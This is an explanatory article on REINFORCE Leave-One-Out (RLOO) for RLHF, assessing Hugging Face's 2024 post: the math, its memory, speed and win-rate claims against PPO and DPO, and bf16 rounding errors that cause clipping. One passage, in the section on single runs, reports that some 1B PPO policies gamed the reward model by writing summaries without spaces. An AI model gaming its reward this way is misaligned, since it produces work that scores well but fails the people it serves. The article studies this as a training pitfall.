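# "Putting RL back in RLHF": the 2024 Hugging Face post on REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO)

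## What did the post propose, and how does RLOO work?

REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm for training language models on human preferences. *Putting RL back in RLHF*, a Hugging Face blog post of 12 June 2024, introduced an RLOO trainer in TRL, the company's open-source library for training language models after pretraining. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credits the post to S. C. Huang, A. Ahmadian and Cohere For AI, Cohere's research lab. Arash Ahmadian was also the lead author of the Cohere paper that had recommended RLOO for training on human preferences a few months earlier.

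Huang and Ahmadian claimed that the trainer needs roughly 50 to 70% less GPU memory than Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the usual algorithm for RLHF, and runs two to three times as fast. They also claimed that it produces text about as good as PPO's and consistently outperforms "offline" methods such as Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which train on a fixed dataset.

### Training on human preferences

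Nobody can write down a formula for a good summary or a helpful answer, but people can usually pick the better of two. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these choices to train a language model in three stages. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on prompts paired with good answers. Next, they train a reward model. People compare two completions (a model's full responses) for the same prompt, and the reward model learns to give the preferred one a higher score. In the last stage, the fine-tuned model, now called the policy, writes completions for many prompts, the reward model scores each one, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring completions more likely.

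The score only approximates human judgement, and Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) warn in *Back to Basics* that a policy loses coherence if it optimises the score without restraint. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model, and subtract a penalty from the reward that grows as the policy's probabilities move away from the reference model's. The penalty is based on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. A coefficient, β, sets the penalty's strength.

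PPO became the standard algorithm for the last stage, largely because OpenAI was known to have used a variant of it for ChatGPT. Two of its features matter here, and the first is the value model. A reward of 5 is good on a prompt where the policy usually gets 2 but bad on one where it usually gets 8, so the algorithm needs a baseline, which is the expected reward. The reward minus the baseline is called the advantage. PPO gets its baseline from the value model, a second large network that must be trained alongside the policy and predicts future reward at every token of a partly written completion.

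PPO also uses clipping. It often takes several gradient steps on one batch of completions, and after the first step the policy is no longer the same model that generated them. For each token, PPO computes the probability ratio, which is the token's current probability divided by its probability when it was sampled. A token contributes no gradient if its advantage is positive and the ratio is above a limit such as 1.2, or if its advantage is negative and the ratio is below a limit such as 0.8.

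DPO removes most of this. It takes pairs of preferred and rejected completions and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the reference model. It has no separate reward model, and the policy generates no completions during training. Ahmadian and colleagues class DPO among the "RL-free" methods. By 2024, people could therefore do RLHF without reinforcement learning, which explains the post's title. Huang and Ahmadian wanted to put reinforcement learning back in a form that people who had found PPO too demanding could use.

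### Where the method comes from

The name REINFORCE in RLOO comes from Williams (1992), *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. Williams described a class of update rules for neural networks with random outputs and showed that they adjust the weights along the gradient of expected reward. After the network acts and receives a reward, the update subtracts a baseline from the reward and changes the weights in proportion to the difference. The action becomes more likely if the difference is positive and less likely if it is negative.

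REINFORCE is noisy on its own, so a great deal depends on the choice of baseline, which it leaves open. A common choice that takes little compute is the average of all rewards seen so far in training. In *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!*, Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2019) trained a model on the travelling salesman problem, planning short tours through 20 cities. For each map, they instead sampled several tours and judged each one against the others. This approach needed less data for the same performance, and no extra network.

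Ahmadian and colleagues credit RLOO to that workshop paper, but the idea is older. Kool, van Hoof and Welling themselves attribute the baseline to Mnih and Rezende (2016) in *Estimating Gradients for Discrete Random Variables by Sampling without Replacement* (2020). *ARMS* (2021), a paper on gradients for binary variables, cites Salimans and Knowles (2014) for it. The phrase "leave-one-out baseline" appeared in *Learning Hard Alignments with Variational Inference* (2017). The estimator was therefore at least five years old, and arguably ten, when Hugging Face released its implementation. The 2024 work added the argument that RLOO is unusually well suited to language models.

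### The case against PPO's machinery

Ahmadian and colleagues argue that plain REINFORCE suits RLHF better than earlier results on text suggested. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every step, and several earlier papers had found the method too noisy for that many choices. They say those papers mostly started from random or weak models, whereas the policy in RLHF has already been pretrained and fine-tuned. Given a prompt, it puts nearly all its probability on a handful of plausible next tokens, so the number of likely actions is small. If they are right, the gradient is less noisy than researchers feared, and PPO's extra machinery addresses a problem that RLHF hardly has.

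Ahmadian and colleagues tested this by varying λ, a parameter between 0 and 1 in Generalized Advantage Estimation, the formula PPO uses to compute advantages. At λ = 0, PPO relies on the value model and computes a token's advantage from the change in predicted reward between that token and the next. This reduces noise, but any error in the value model's predictions becomes a systematic error, or bias, in the gradient. At λ = 1, PPO uses the reward the completion actually received, which is noisier but unbiased. They ran PPO with λ set to 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1 on a Llama model with 7 billion parameters, using a dialogue dataset from Anthropic. Reward rose with each increase in λ and was highest at λ = 1, the noisiest setting.

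Clipping also rarely affected the loss, doing so less than 5% of the time on average across all the combinations of model and dataset tested. With clipping switched off, and then with the probability ratio removed as well, training went as well as before or very slightly better.

These experiments are modest. The curves cover about 80 training steps and plot the score from the same reward model the policy was trained against, and Ahmadian and colleagues say they did not study whether such scores diverge from real quality. The clipping result also depends on the training setup. The ratio is exactly 1 at the first gradient step on each batch, so clipping has little effect unless the developer takes many steps before sampling again. The λ test alone does not justify removing the value model, since PPO at λ = 1 still uses a learned network as its baseline. The paper's win rates are better evidence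 for removing it, because REINFORCE with a simple running average as its baseline did as well as the version with a learned baseline, or somewhat better.

Their remaining argument is about the shape of the problem, and I find no experiment is needed to see its force.

The reward model scores only finished text. PPO treats every token as a separate action with its own reward, but for all tokens except the last, that reward is only the KL penalty. Once the policy picks a token, the next step is also predictable, because the token is simply added to the text. Ahmadian and colleagues conclude that one can just as well treat the whole completion as a single action taken in response to the prompt. The argument is weaker where intermediate steps earn their own rewards, a setting they did not explore.

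### One update, step by step

RLOO needs three models in memory (the policy, the reference model and the reward model), while PPO needs four. For each prompt, the policy generates k completions independently. Ahmadian and colleagues used k = 2 and k = 4.

**The reward.** Each completion gets a single number:

reward = score − β × (log-probability under the policy − log-probability under the reference model)

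The log-probability of a completion is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the bracket is also a sum of differences, one per token. Huang and Ahmadian illustrate this with a three-token completion. The policy gives the tokens log-probabilities of −12.3, −8.3 and −2.3, and the reference model gives −11.3, −8.4 and −2.0. The differences are −1.0, 0.1 and −0.3, which add up to −1.2. The reward model's score is 1.0.

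The post's code mistakenly adds the differences to the score here, when it should subtract the penalty. It also leaves out β, and gets a reward of −0.2. The correct formula appears in *RLOO Trainer*, TRL's documentation page from Hugging Face, and in the Cohere paper. With β = 1, it gives 1.0 + 1.2 = 2.2. A policy trained with the snippet's version would earn more, on average, for moving away from the reference model. The term is smaller in practice. Hugging Face's own example runs set β to 0.03, which would make the reward 1.036.

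The penalty raises the reward here because the policy assigns this completion only about 30% of the probability that the reference model does. The difference in log-probability can be positive or negative for a single completion, but its average over everything the policy might write, which is the KL divergence, is never negative.

Each completion's baseline is the average reward of the other completions for the same prompt. In the post's example, four completions of one prompt have rewards of 1, 2, 5 and 8.

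| Completion | Reward | Average of the other three | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | −4 |
| 2 | 2 | 4.67 | −2.67 |
| 3 | 5 | 3.67 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 8 | 2.67 | 5.33 |

The example has two more prompts, with rewards of 2, 3, 6 and 9 for one and 3, 4, 7 and 10 for the other. Their advantages are the same as those in the table. Some prompts get higher scores than others, and computing the baseline separately for each prompt removes that difference. Using the average of all twelve rewards, which is 5, as the baseline would not remove it. The third completion would have an advantage of 0 on the first prompt and 2 on the last, although on both prompts its reward ranks second and exceeds the average of the other three by the same amount.

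**The gradient.** The algorithm then multiplies each completion's advantage by the gradient of its log-probability, and averages over the k completions:

update direction = average of (advantage × ∇ log p(y))

Here p(y) is the policy's probability of writing completion y for this prompt, and ∇ log p(y) is the direction in weight space that raises it fastest. In the example, the fourth completion gets a strong push up and the first gets a somewhat weaker push down. (The trainer computes this gradient through PPO's loss function to reuse code.) Since log p(y) is a sum over tokens, every token in a completion gets the same push, so a good opening sentence in a bad answer is pushed down with the rest. PPO can in principle use its value model to assign different credit to different tokens, and Lambert lists this token-level credit among the differences between the two methods.

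The post's snippets omit another sign. They define the REINFORCE loss as advantage times log-probability, but an optimiser minimises the loss, so the product needs a minus sign in front. Lambert's version of the code includes it.

### Why the baseline does no harm

Subtracting a baseline from the reward does not, on average, change what the policy learns, provided the baseline is independent of the completion it applies to. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) contains the following short proof.

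Write g(y) for ∇ log p(y). By the chain rule, g(y) = ∇p(y) / p(y). Its average over completions drawn from the policy is therefore

E[g(y)] = Σ p(y) × ∇p(y) / p(y) = ∇ Σ p(y) = ∇1 = 0,

because the probabilities of all possible completions always add up to 1, whatever the weights. Now take another completion, y′, which the policy wrote independently for the same prompt. The average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages, so

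E[R(y′) × g(y)] = E[R(y′)] × E[g(y)] = 0.

The leave-one-out baseline is an average of such R(y′) terms. Each contributes zero to the expected gradient, so the baseline leaves it unchanged. The KL penalty makes the reward depend on the policy's weights, and the update ignores that dependence. The expected value of the missing term is −β × E[g(y)], which is also zero.

The proof fails if a completion's own reward enters its baseline, but using the plain average of all k rewards only multiplies the gradient by (k − 1)/k, leaving its direction unchanged. In the example, the plain average of the four rewards is 4, so the advantages would be −3, −2, 1 and 4, exactly three quarters of the values in the table. Programmers therefore compute one average per prompt, subtract it from every reward, and multiply by k/(k − 1) to recover the leave-one-out result.

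RLOO's gradient estimate is unbiased but can still be noisy. With k = 2, the baseline is the reward of one other completion, so the advantage has twice the variance it would have if the baseline were the true expected reward. With k = 4, the variance is only one third higher. Using more completions makes the baseline less noisy, but the policy has to generate them all. Ahmadian and colleagues acknowledge this added sampling time as a tradeoff for not using a value model.

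## Do the measurements support the claims about PPO and DPO?

### Memory

Most of the 50 to 70% memory saving that Hugging Face claimed has to come from dropping the value model, which saves roughly 44% if all the models are the same size. Training a model with Adam, the usual optimiser, takes about 16 bytes per parameter: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight, and 8 for two running averages. A frozen model needs only the 2 bytes for each weight. PPO trains two models and keeps two frozen, so it needs 2 × 16 + 2 × 2 = 36 bytes per parameter. RLOO trains one and keeps two frozen, so it needs 16 + 2 × 2 = 20. With 6.9 billion parameters per model, the total falls from about 248 GB to 138 GB.

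The memory saving on each GPU can be smaller. According to Hugging Face's documentation for TRL 0.9.4, the 1B RLOO run gave every GPU a full copy of the weights and divided only the gradients and the optimiser's data among the GPUs. With eight GPUs, PPO would need 11.5 bytes per parameter on each GPU and RLOO would need 7.75, or 33% less.

Training also stores activations, the intermediate results used to compute gradients. PPO stores them for both the policy and the value model, so RLOO saves memory here too by dropping the value model. But the value model is no larger than the policy and uses no more memory for any purpose, so dropping it cannot save more than half of the total if everything else stays the same.

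A 70% reduction in memory must have some further cause. Batch size does not seem to explain it at 1B, because the commands in the RLOO documentation and on Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* page both have each GPU train on 16 completions at a time. PPO's code may have used memory less efficiently, or the measurements may have counted memory that the software had reserved but was not using. A developer who switches from PPO to RLOO and changes nothing else should expect memory use to fall by between a third and a half.

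### Speed

Hugging Face also reported that RLOO ran twice as fast as PPO at 1B and up to three times as fast at 6.9B. Dropping the value model can at most halve the computation, and in practice it saves less because the policy still has to generate all the completions. It therefore can't fully explain a threefold speedup.

The settings may explain why PPO trained more slowly. Hugging Face's 1B RLOO command makes two training passes over each batch of completions, while its PPO command keeps the default of four. If the PPO runs in the post also used four, PPO trained two models instead of one for twice as many passes, which is four times as much gradient computation per completion. Changing one setting to give PPO two passes would halve its gradient computation.

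Memory use also affects speed. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, describe the PPO code on which Hugging Face based both trainers. To fit PPO at 6.9B parameters, they moved the reference and reward models from GPU memory to the computer's main memory, which is much slower for the GPU to access. RLOO leaves more GPU memory free, so it can avoid some of these transfers or process larger batches.

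*Asynchronous RLHF* (Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence that a value model can more than double training time. The team trained an 8B chatbot on eight GPUs with PPO and with online DPO, which needs no value model. Both runs made a single pass over the data and used 100,000 completions. PPO took 507 minutes and online DPO took 213. The team attributes the difference to the time spent training the value model and to the smaller batches needed to fit it in memory. Although online DPO is a different method from RLOO, it keeps the same three models in memory, so a factor of two or somewhat more is believable for RLOO too.

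RLOO generates several completions per prompt, but this did not add to the generation time in Hugging Face's benchmark because the budget was 1,000,000 episodes, and an episode is one completion. With k = 2, RLOO therefore trained on 500,000 prompts, where PPO would train on a million. The training set has only 116,722 Reddit posts, so RLOO still went through it more than four times. Using half as many prompts would be a bigger disadvantage on a task where new prompts are more useful than second attempts at old ones.

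The benchmark also suits RLOO because its summaries are at most 53 tokens long. On tasks with long completions, generation takes a larger share of the total time, and dropping the value model does not speed up generation. Long completions also vary more in length, and RLOO cannot compute a baseline until the slowest completion for a prompt has finished. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this wait as a barrier for GRPO, a related method that also compares completions for the same prompt.

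### Hugging Face's win rates

To test quality, Hugging Face trained open language models from the Pythia family, with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, to summarise Reddit posts. The starting models and reward models came from Huang and colleagues. GPT-4 then compared each summary with one written by a person, and the win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the model's summary.

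Hugging Face's 6.9B model reached a 78.7% win rate with k = 2. Ahmadian and colleagues had reported 74.2% with k = 2 and 77.9% with k = 4 for a model of the same size on the same task. Hugging Face reasonably took its result as a sign that the trainer worked, but the result is not evidence that the new implementation is better. Ahmadian and colleagues used their own starting and reward models and trained for 600 steps with batches of 512, so they probably used roughly 300,000 completions, compared with Hugging Face's million. They also judged only 1,000 test prompts, few enough for chance alone to move a win rate by two or three points, so 78.7% and 77.9% are indistinguishable.

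The 1B model won 40.1% of its comparisons with human summaries, up from 21.3% before reinforcement learning. Hugging Face's documentation for TRL 0.9.4 gives 53.2%, up from 34.4%, for a 1B run with GPT-3.5 as judge. The trained model usually loses to the human summaries under one judge and usually wins under the other, but the gain is 18.8 points in both cases. This suggests that improvements are easier to compare across judges than the win rates themselves, although two judges are limited evidence.

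None of these figures compares RLOO with PPO or DPO. The post makes those comparisons in a chart, and its text gives neither the win rates for PPO and DPO nor the number of runs. The closest published figures for PPO come from other evaluations, and their results conflict.

At 6.9B, the measurements fit the claim that RLOO is competitive. Huang and colleagues reported that GPT-3.5 preferred their best PPO model's summaries to the human ones nearly 80% of the time. That model had the same starting point and reward model as the RLOO model. If GPT-3.5 also gives higher win rates than GPT-4 at this size, PPO's win rate under GPT-4 would probably have been somewhat below RLOO's 78.7%.

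At 1B, PPO looks better than RLOO. Hugging Face reports that a PPO run rose from 33.0% to 64.7%, with GPT-4o mini as judge. This run also used the starting and reward models from Huang and colleagues and a budget of a million episodes. The starting model scored about the same with either judge, 34.4% with GPT-3.5 and 33.0% with GPT-4o mini, yet PPO gained 31.7 points and RLOO 18.8. The two judges may still score trained models differently, and PPO made more passes over the data.

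Single runs at this size are also unreliable. Huang and colleagues trained 1B PPO models from four random seeds, and two of them learned to exploit the reward model, earning higher rewards than the others by writing summaries without spaces between words. GPT-3.5 preferred those summaries to the human ones less than 20% of the time. The 1B reward model also agreed with GPT-3.5's preferences only about 40% of the time, against 77% for the 6.9B reward model. I would therefore give the 6.9B results more weight, though they too rest on very few runs.

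### Was PPO well tuned?

The Cohere paper has the most complete published comparison. Ahmadian and colleagues trained Pythia 6.9B on the Reddit summarization task, and both Pythia 6.9B and Llama 7B on Anthropic's dialogue data. They used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with human-written ones, and their dialogue replies with the dataset's preferred replies. The table gives win rates in per cent.

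| Method | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, k = 4 | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RLOO, k = 2 | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| REINFORCE, running average as baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| PPO with λ = 1 and no clipping | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |

RLOO beats PPO in every comparison, by as much as 32 points. A gap that large raises the suspicion that something went wrong with PPO, especially on Llama, where its replies averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with about 60 for RLOO and 104 for DPO. GPT-4 judged which reply was more helpful, and a reply of a dozen words will often lose. The policy had probably settled on very short answers, which isn't inevitable with PPO.

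The fourth row of the table supports this reading. The version in that row keeps the value model, so it needs as much memory as ordinary PPO. Changing λ and removing clipping raised the Llama win rate from 32.0% to 52.3%, so about 20 points of RLOO's 32-point lead over ordinary PPO came from settings that a PPO user can change. The remaining 12 points are a fairer estimate of RLOO's advantage on that task. The corresponding figure for summaries is 7.5 points.

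Ahmadian and colleagues tried three learning rates for RLOO and two for PPO, but the extra one made no difference because they ended up using the same rate for every method. The larger doubt concerns the parts that only PPO has, such as the value model. A defender of RLOO can fairly reply that if a capable team finds PPO hard to set up, most users will too, and that RLOO has fewer settings to get wrong.

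People who had worked longer on PPO had a higher opinion of it. Interconnects' *RLHF roundup*, a newsletter post by someone who co-wrote the paper *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, reports that people in industry privately put PPO's advantage over DPO at "well more than 5% on average". This is hearsay, and the post notes that nobody specified which evaluations the figure referred to. But it is hard to reconcile with the Cohere table, where DPO beats PPO by 30 points on Llama.

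Noukhovitch and colleagues trained a 1B model with RLOO on school mathematics problems and compared it with a carefully tuned PPO baseline from the VinePPO paper by Kazemnejad and colleagues. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The PPO model solved 50.3% of the test problems and the RLOO model 50.0%, up from 40.3% before training. RLOO took 385 minutes. PPO took 864 minutes on GPUs with more memory, but it also used more completions. VinePPO, a PPO variant that uses extra samples, reached 53.4% but took about 68 hours.

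This test uses one small model and a task without human preferences, but it is the cleanest available comparison of RLOO with a strong PPO baseline. It supports Hugging Face's modest claim that RLOO is competitive with PPO, but not the Cohere paper's stronger claim that RLOO is better. RLOO still needs less compute than PPO, which is the main reason to use it.

### DPO, offline and online

RLOO also has a higher win rate than DPO throughout the Cohere table, so "consistently outperforms" is literally correct there. Its lead is 8 to 11 points on summaries and 5 to 9 on dialogue with Pythia. With Llama, the lead is only 0.3 points for k = 2 and 2.2 for k = 4, both too small to distinguish from a tie with 1,000 test prompts.

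The Llama result is hard to interpret because DPO's replies were the longest of any method, and language models acting as judges often rate longer text higher. Huang and colleagues found that PPO's win rate rose with the length of its summaries, but they could not tell whether the longer summaries were better or GPT-3.5 was biased towards length. At equal length, DPO might fall further behind RLOO. Ahmadian and colleagues did not collect human judgements, which could have helped to show whether length affected the result.

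There is some independent reason to expect DPO to do worse. A model trained with DPO has an implied reward, calculated from how much training has raised or lowered a completion's probability. Huang and colleagues compared this implied reward with ordinary reward models trained on the same pairs in the same order. The implied reward predicted human preferences less accurately at all three model sizes and with all four random seeds, though Huang and colleagues did not establish why.

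Hugging Face cites two 2024 studies, by Guo and colleagues and by Tang and colleagues, for the general claim that online methods beat offline ones. Noukhovitch and colleagues summarise the Tang study as showing that offline methods do worse because the policy gets no feedback on its own text. They also cite a third study, by Xu and colleagues, for the claim that online methods do better.

These studies are good support for generating completions during training, but they provide little evidence for RLOO in particular. Guo and colleagues used online DPO, in which the policy generates two completions for a prompt, a judge or reward model ranks them, and the policy is trained on the ranked pair with DPO's usual loss. This requires no policy-gradient algorithm such as REINFORCE. People who like DPO's loss can therefore also benefit from fresh data, so the relevant competitor for RLOO is online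 DPO.

RLOO and online DPO are closely related. Ahmadian and colleagues show that with k = 2, RLOO raises the probability of the better completion and lowers that of the worse one, with updates proportional to the difference in their rewards. Online DPO does much the same but uses only the ranking, and its updates shrink once the policy clearly favors the better completion.

Noukhovitch and colleagues compared online DPO with RLOO and found that online DPO did slightly better. It solved 52.2% of the mathematics problems and took 218 minutes, while RLOO solved 50.0% and took 385 minutes. Both methods generated four completions per problem, but online DPO trained only on the best and the worst. They also report that online DPO needed almost no tuning, unlike PPO and RLOO. This is awkward for the idea that RLOO is the accessible choice, particularly since Huang worked on both projects.

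### Training on older completions

*Asynchronous RLHF* was mainly about how much staleness each method could tolerate when the policy learns from completions that a slightly older version of itself wrote. This happens when generation and training run at the same time on separate GPUs, which is efficient because the two need different software to run fast.

They trained a 410M Pythia model on the Reddit task, with a larger reward model standing in for human judgement. Between rounds of generation, the policy took N updates, each on a new part of the stored completions. At N = 1 all the data is fresh, but as N grows, the later updates in each round use staler data. PPO did best at N = 1. PPO and RLOO lost much of their performance as N rose, while online DPO kept far more. At N = 64, only online DPO still learned a reasonable amount.

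Noukhovitch and colleagues tested a modified RLOO, adding PPO's probability ratio and clipping because plain RLOO does not correct for completions generated by an older version of the model. Another variant, with the same gradient as plain RLOO, fell to a win rate of zero at N = 16. Noukhovitch and colleagues suggest that online DPO is robust because it contrasts a better completion with a worse one. This cannot be the whole explanation, since RLOO with k = 2 makes the same contrast. It may matter more that DPO's gradient shrinks as the better completion becomes relatively more likely.

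Staleness mattered little in the post's own benchmark, which took four gradient steps per batch, but it has become more important as developers have moved to asynchronous training. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, found that with very stale data a few completions dominate each REINFORCE or GRPO update, which makes the gradient much noisier. Their method lowers the learning rate when this happens and uses a baseline designed for stale data. It kept training stable with completions up to 128 steps old, without a value model. *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (2025) reports faster training and better results with a different objective than with online DPO, the previous leader, on tasks that include learning from preferences.

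## Why did rounding errors discard part of the training data?

### PPO's loss in a REINFORCE trainer

The RLOO trainer reuses PPO's loss, which multiplies the advantage by the probability ratio, whereas REINFORCE multiplies it by the log-probability. The two losses have the same gradient as long as the policy has not changed since it wrote the completion. If p is the current probability and p_old the probability at sampling, then

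∇(p / p_old) = (p / p_old) × ∇ log p,

and the factor in front of ∇ log p is 1 when p equals p_old.

Hugging Face demonstrates this with a vocabulary of four tokens. The model's raw scores for them are 1, 2, 1 and 1, which give the second token a probability of about 0.475. If the policy picks that token and the advantage is 1, the gradient under either loss is 0.5246 for the second score (one minus the token's probability) and −0.1749 for each of the others (minus that token's probability).

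The match is exact only for the first gradient step on a batch. Hugging Face's documentation describes RLOO as the case with one pass over the data and one mini-batch, and therefore one step, and says this "is how we implement RLOO in TRL". But the benchmark commands on the same page set two passes and two mini-batches, which makes four steps. The benchmark therefore ran PPO's clipped loss with a leave-one-out baseline, treating each completion as a single action. That is a reasonable algorithm, but its results depend on clipping, which plain REINFORCE does not have.

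### Two probabilities for the same token

Computing the ratio requires each token's probability at sampling, which the trainer took from the log-probabilities recorded during generation. The model generates text one token at a time, while the training pass processes the whole text at once. The two calculations are mathematically equivalent, but they round intermediate results differently, so the ratio can differ from 1 before any update has taken place.

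The size of the error depends on the number format. bf16 covers the same range as fp32 but has only 7 bits for the digits after the leading one, so the next number above 1 is 1.0078. fp16 has a narrower range but 10 such bits, so its next number above 1 is 1.00098. Hugging Face printed the ratios for 18 tokens from two completions, all computed before the first update.

| Format | Standard deviation of the ratio | Smallest | Largest |
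|---|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 0.000007 | 0.99999 | 1.00001 |
| fp16 | 0.0042 | 0.992 | 1.012 |
| bf16 | 0.051 | 0.895 | 1.094 |

Even in bf16, none of these ratios reaches the clipping limits of 0.8 and 1.2. Hugging Face found that PPO, which clips each token separately, lost the gradient for only about 3% of the data, compared with 20 to 40% for RLOO.

### Why whole completions suffer more

RLOO uses one ratio for the whole completion, which is the product of all the token ratios. The logarithm of that product is the sum of the errors in the tokens' log probabilities, and this sum varies more widely as the completion gets longer.

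As a rough calculation, if each token's log-ratio has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.051, the sum over a 50-token completion (close to the benchmark's maximum of 53) has a standard deviation of 0.051 × √50, or 0.36. The clipping limits correspond to log-ratios of −0.22 and 0.18, so about 57% of completions would fall outside them. Clipping removes the gradient in about half of these cases, depending on the sign of the advantage, so about 29% of all completions would lose their gradient. In fp16 the sum's standard deviation would be 0.03, and almost no completion would reach a limit.

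The result falls in the middle of the reported range, but the agreement is partly luck. The same assumptions predict that PPO would clip about one token in 10,000, far below the reported 3%. Changes in the policy may explain some of the difference, since the 3% may include steps after the first. Real rounding errors probably also have more outliers than a normal distribution.

The calculation also suggests that the trainer discarded long completions more often than short ones. Under the same assumptions, it would drop 11% of completions with 10 tokens and 39% of those with 200. Clipping at random would be like training on a smaller batch, but clipping long completions more often also gives short ones more influence over the update. The trained models still reached good win rates, perhaps because all the summaries were short.

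### The mistake in the post's example

Hugging Face illustrates the effect on whole completions with two bf16 ratios, 1.0625 and 12.1875, and concludes that the second completion loses its gradient entirely. The 12.1875 comes from a counting error. The printout has ten log-probabilities per completion from generation but only nine from the training pass, and the calculation sums all of them. For the second completion, the ten generation values add up to −24.63 and the nine training values to −22.07. Almost all of the difference comes from the tenth token, whose log-probability is −2.58. Over the nine tokens that both lists contain, the ratio is 0.98, well inside the limits. The extra token doesn't change the first completion's ratio because its log-probability there is zero.

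The printed token ratios are also inverted, though this barely affects their spread. The stated formula divides the training probability by the generation probability, but the printed values match the generation probability divided by the training probability.

The example's ratio of 12.1875 appears only if the summed log-probabilities are rounded to bf16. Exact sums of the printed values would give 12.9. In bf16, numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, and those between 32 and 64 are 0.25 apart. In the higher range, two sums that differ by a single step give a ratio of 1.28 or 0.78, both outside the clipping limits. A 50-token summary reaches that range if its tokens have an average log-probability of −0.64 or lower, which is quite ordinary. If the trainer also summed log-probabilities in bf16, rounding the sums could account for much of the clipping, and doing that one addition in fp32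 would have avoided it.

Hugging Face also blamed rounding because RLOO's clipping rate did not change significantly when the policy took more gradient steps on each batch. Real changes in the policy accumulate from step to step, whereas rounding errors are there from the start. This result is good evidence against policy change as the main cause, although the post gives no rates for the individual settings. It is weaker evidence for rounding, because a counting error like the one in the example would also produce clipping that does not depend on the number of steps. Hugging Face reports no run in fp32 or with clipping switched off, either of which would have been a more direct test.

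### Changing the ratio or the number format

Huang had been looking at the discrepancy since at least February 2024, when he shared a script under his username, vwxyzjn (2024), that computes GPT-2's log-probabilities both from generation and from a separate pass. On 5 June, a week before the post, he reported the bf16 problem as issue 31267 for Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running language models.

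One remedy is to adjust the ratio for length. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025) introduced GSPO, a variant of GRPO that also clips whole completions but computes the ratio from the average of the token log-ratios instead of their sum. The paper's reason for this change also applies to RLOO. Without the adjustment, a few tokens can make the ratio swing dramatically, and completions of different lengths need different clipping limits.

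In the 50-token illustration, averaging shrinks the standard deviation from 0.36 to 0.007. That reduction alone does not prevent rounding errors from triggering clipping, because the clipping limits have to shrink too. With a limit of 1.2 on the averaged ratio, a 50-token completion could become 9,000 times as probable before clipping took effect. GSPO's limits therefore differ from GRPO's by orders of magnitude. Averaging does change the effect of length, because a fixed limit on the average lets the total log-ratio grow in proportion to length, while the total of independent rounding errors grows only with the square root of length. Rounding errors would therefore be less likely to cause clipping in long completions than in short ones, while the reverse is true in the RLOO trainer.

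The ratio may not be needed in the gradient. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) compares a near-copy of GSPO with a version that uses the ratio only to decide which completions to clip. Their reward curves mostly overlap, but the test covers one model on mathematics problems, and the paper calls it preliminary.

A more direct remedy is to make the rounding errors smaller. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) recommends using fp16 for both generation and training. Developers had moved to bf16 because its wide range prevents very small gradients from being rounded to zero. To avoid the same problem, fp16 needs loss scaling, which multiplies the loss by a large number before computing gradients and divides the gradients by it afterwards. Qi and colleagues argue that a pretrained model no longer needs bf16's range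 and would benefit more from fp16's precision. Using a 1.5B reasoning model, they found that the mismatch over whole completions was about 24 times smaller in fp16 than in bf16, where it grew with the length of the completion.

They then trained the model on 1,460 math problems that it could already solve between 20% and 80% of the time, so a sound algorithm should eventually teach it to solve nearly all of them. In bf16, GRPO peaked at 73% in one framework and 84% in another before collapsing. In fp16, a simple policy gradient weighted by the probability ratio reached about 99%. The GRPO variant in these tests used the leave-one-out baseline, so the results are directly relevant to RLOO.

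Qi and colleagues compute both halves of GRPO's clipping ratio with the training software, so the ratio starts at exactly 1 and clipping is not the main source of harm in their experiments. But the completions still come from the generation software, which in effect runs a slightly different policy, and this biases the gradient. Correcting the bias with a further ratio requires an extra pass that adds about 25% to the training compute. Qi and colleagues cite the Cohere paper for the leave-one-out baseline but do not cite the 2024 post, which had already compared bf16 with fp16.

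### "Phantom clipping" in TRL

Hugging Face ran into the clipping problem again in its own library. The company's *Defeating the trainer-generator precision mismatch in TRL* (2026) describes a test of a new GRPO trainer on a deliberately easy task. The reward was minus the number of tokens, so the best policy ends its answer immediately. With the default settings, a 0.6B model did not learn to do this in 100 steps. The team then varied the number formats and the learning rate.

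| Weights stored in | Training computed in | Generation | Learning rate | Did it learn? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fp32 | bf16 | bf16 | 0.000001 | Yes |
| fp32 | fp32 | bf16 | 0.000001 | No |
| fp32 | fp32 | fp32 | 0.000001 | Yes |
| fp32 | fp32 | bf16 | 0.00001 | Yes |
| bf16 | bf16 | bf16 | 0.000001 | No |
| bf16 | bf16 | bf16 | 0.00001 | Yes |
| fp16 | fp16 | fp16 | 0.000001 | Yes |

The team concluded that training fails when generation and training use different precisions and the learning rate is too low to overcome the error. This doesn't explain the failure in the fifth row, where both use bf16. There, small updates to the weights are lost because bf16 numbers just above 1 are 0.0078 apart, so adding a millionth to a weight of 1 rounds back to 1.

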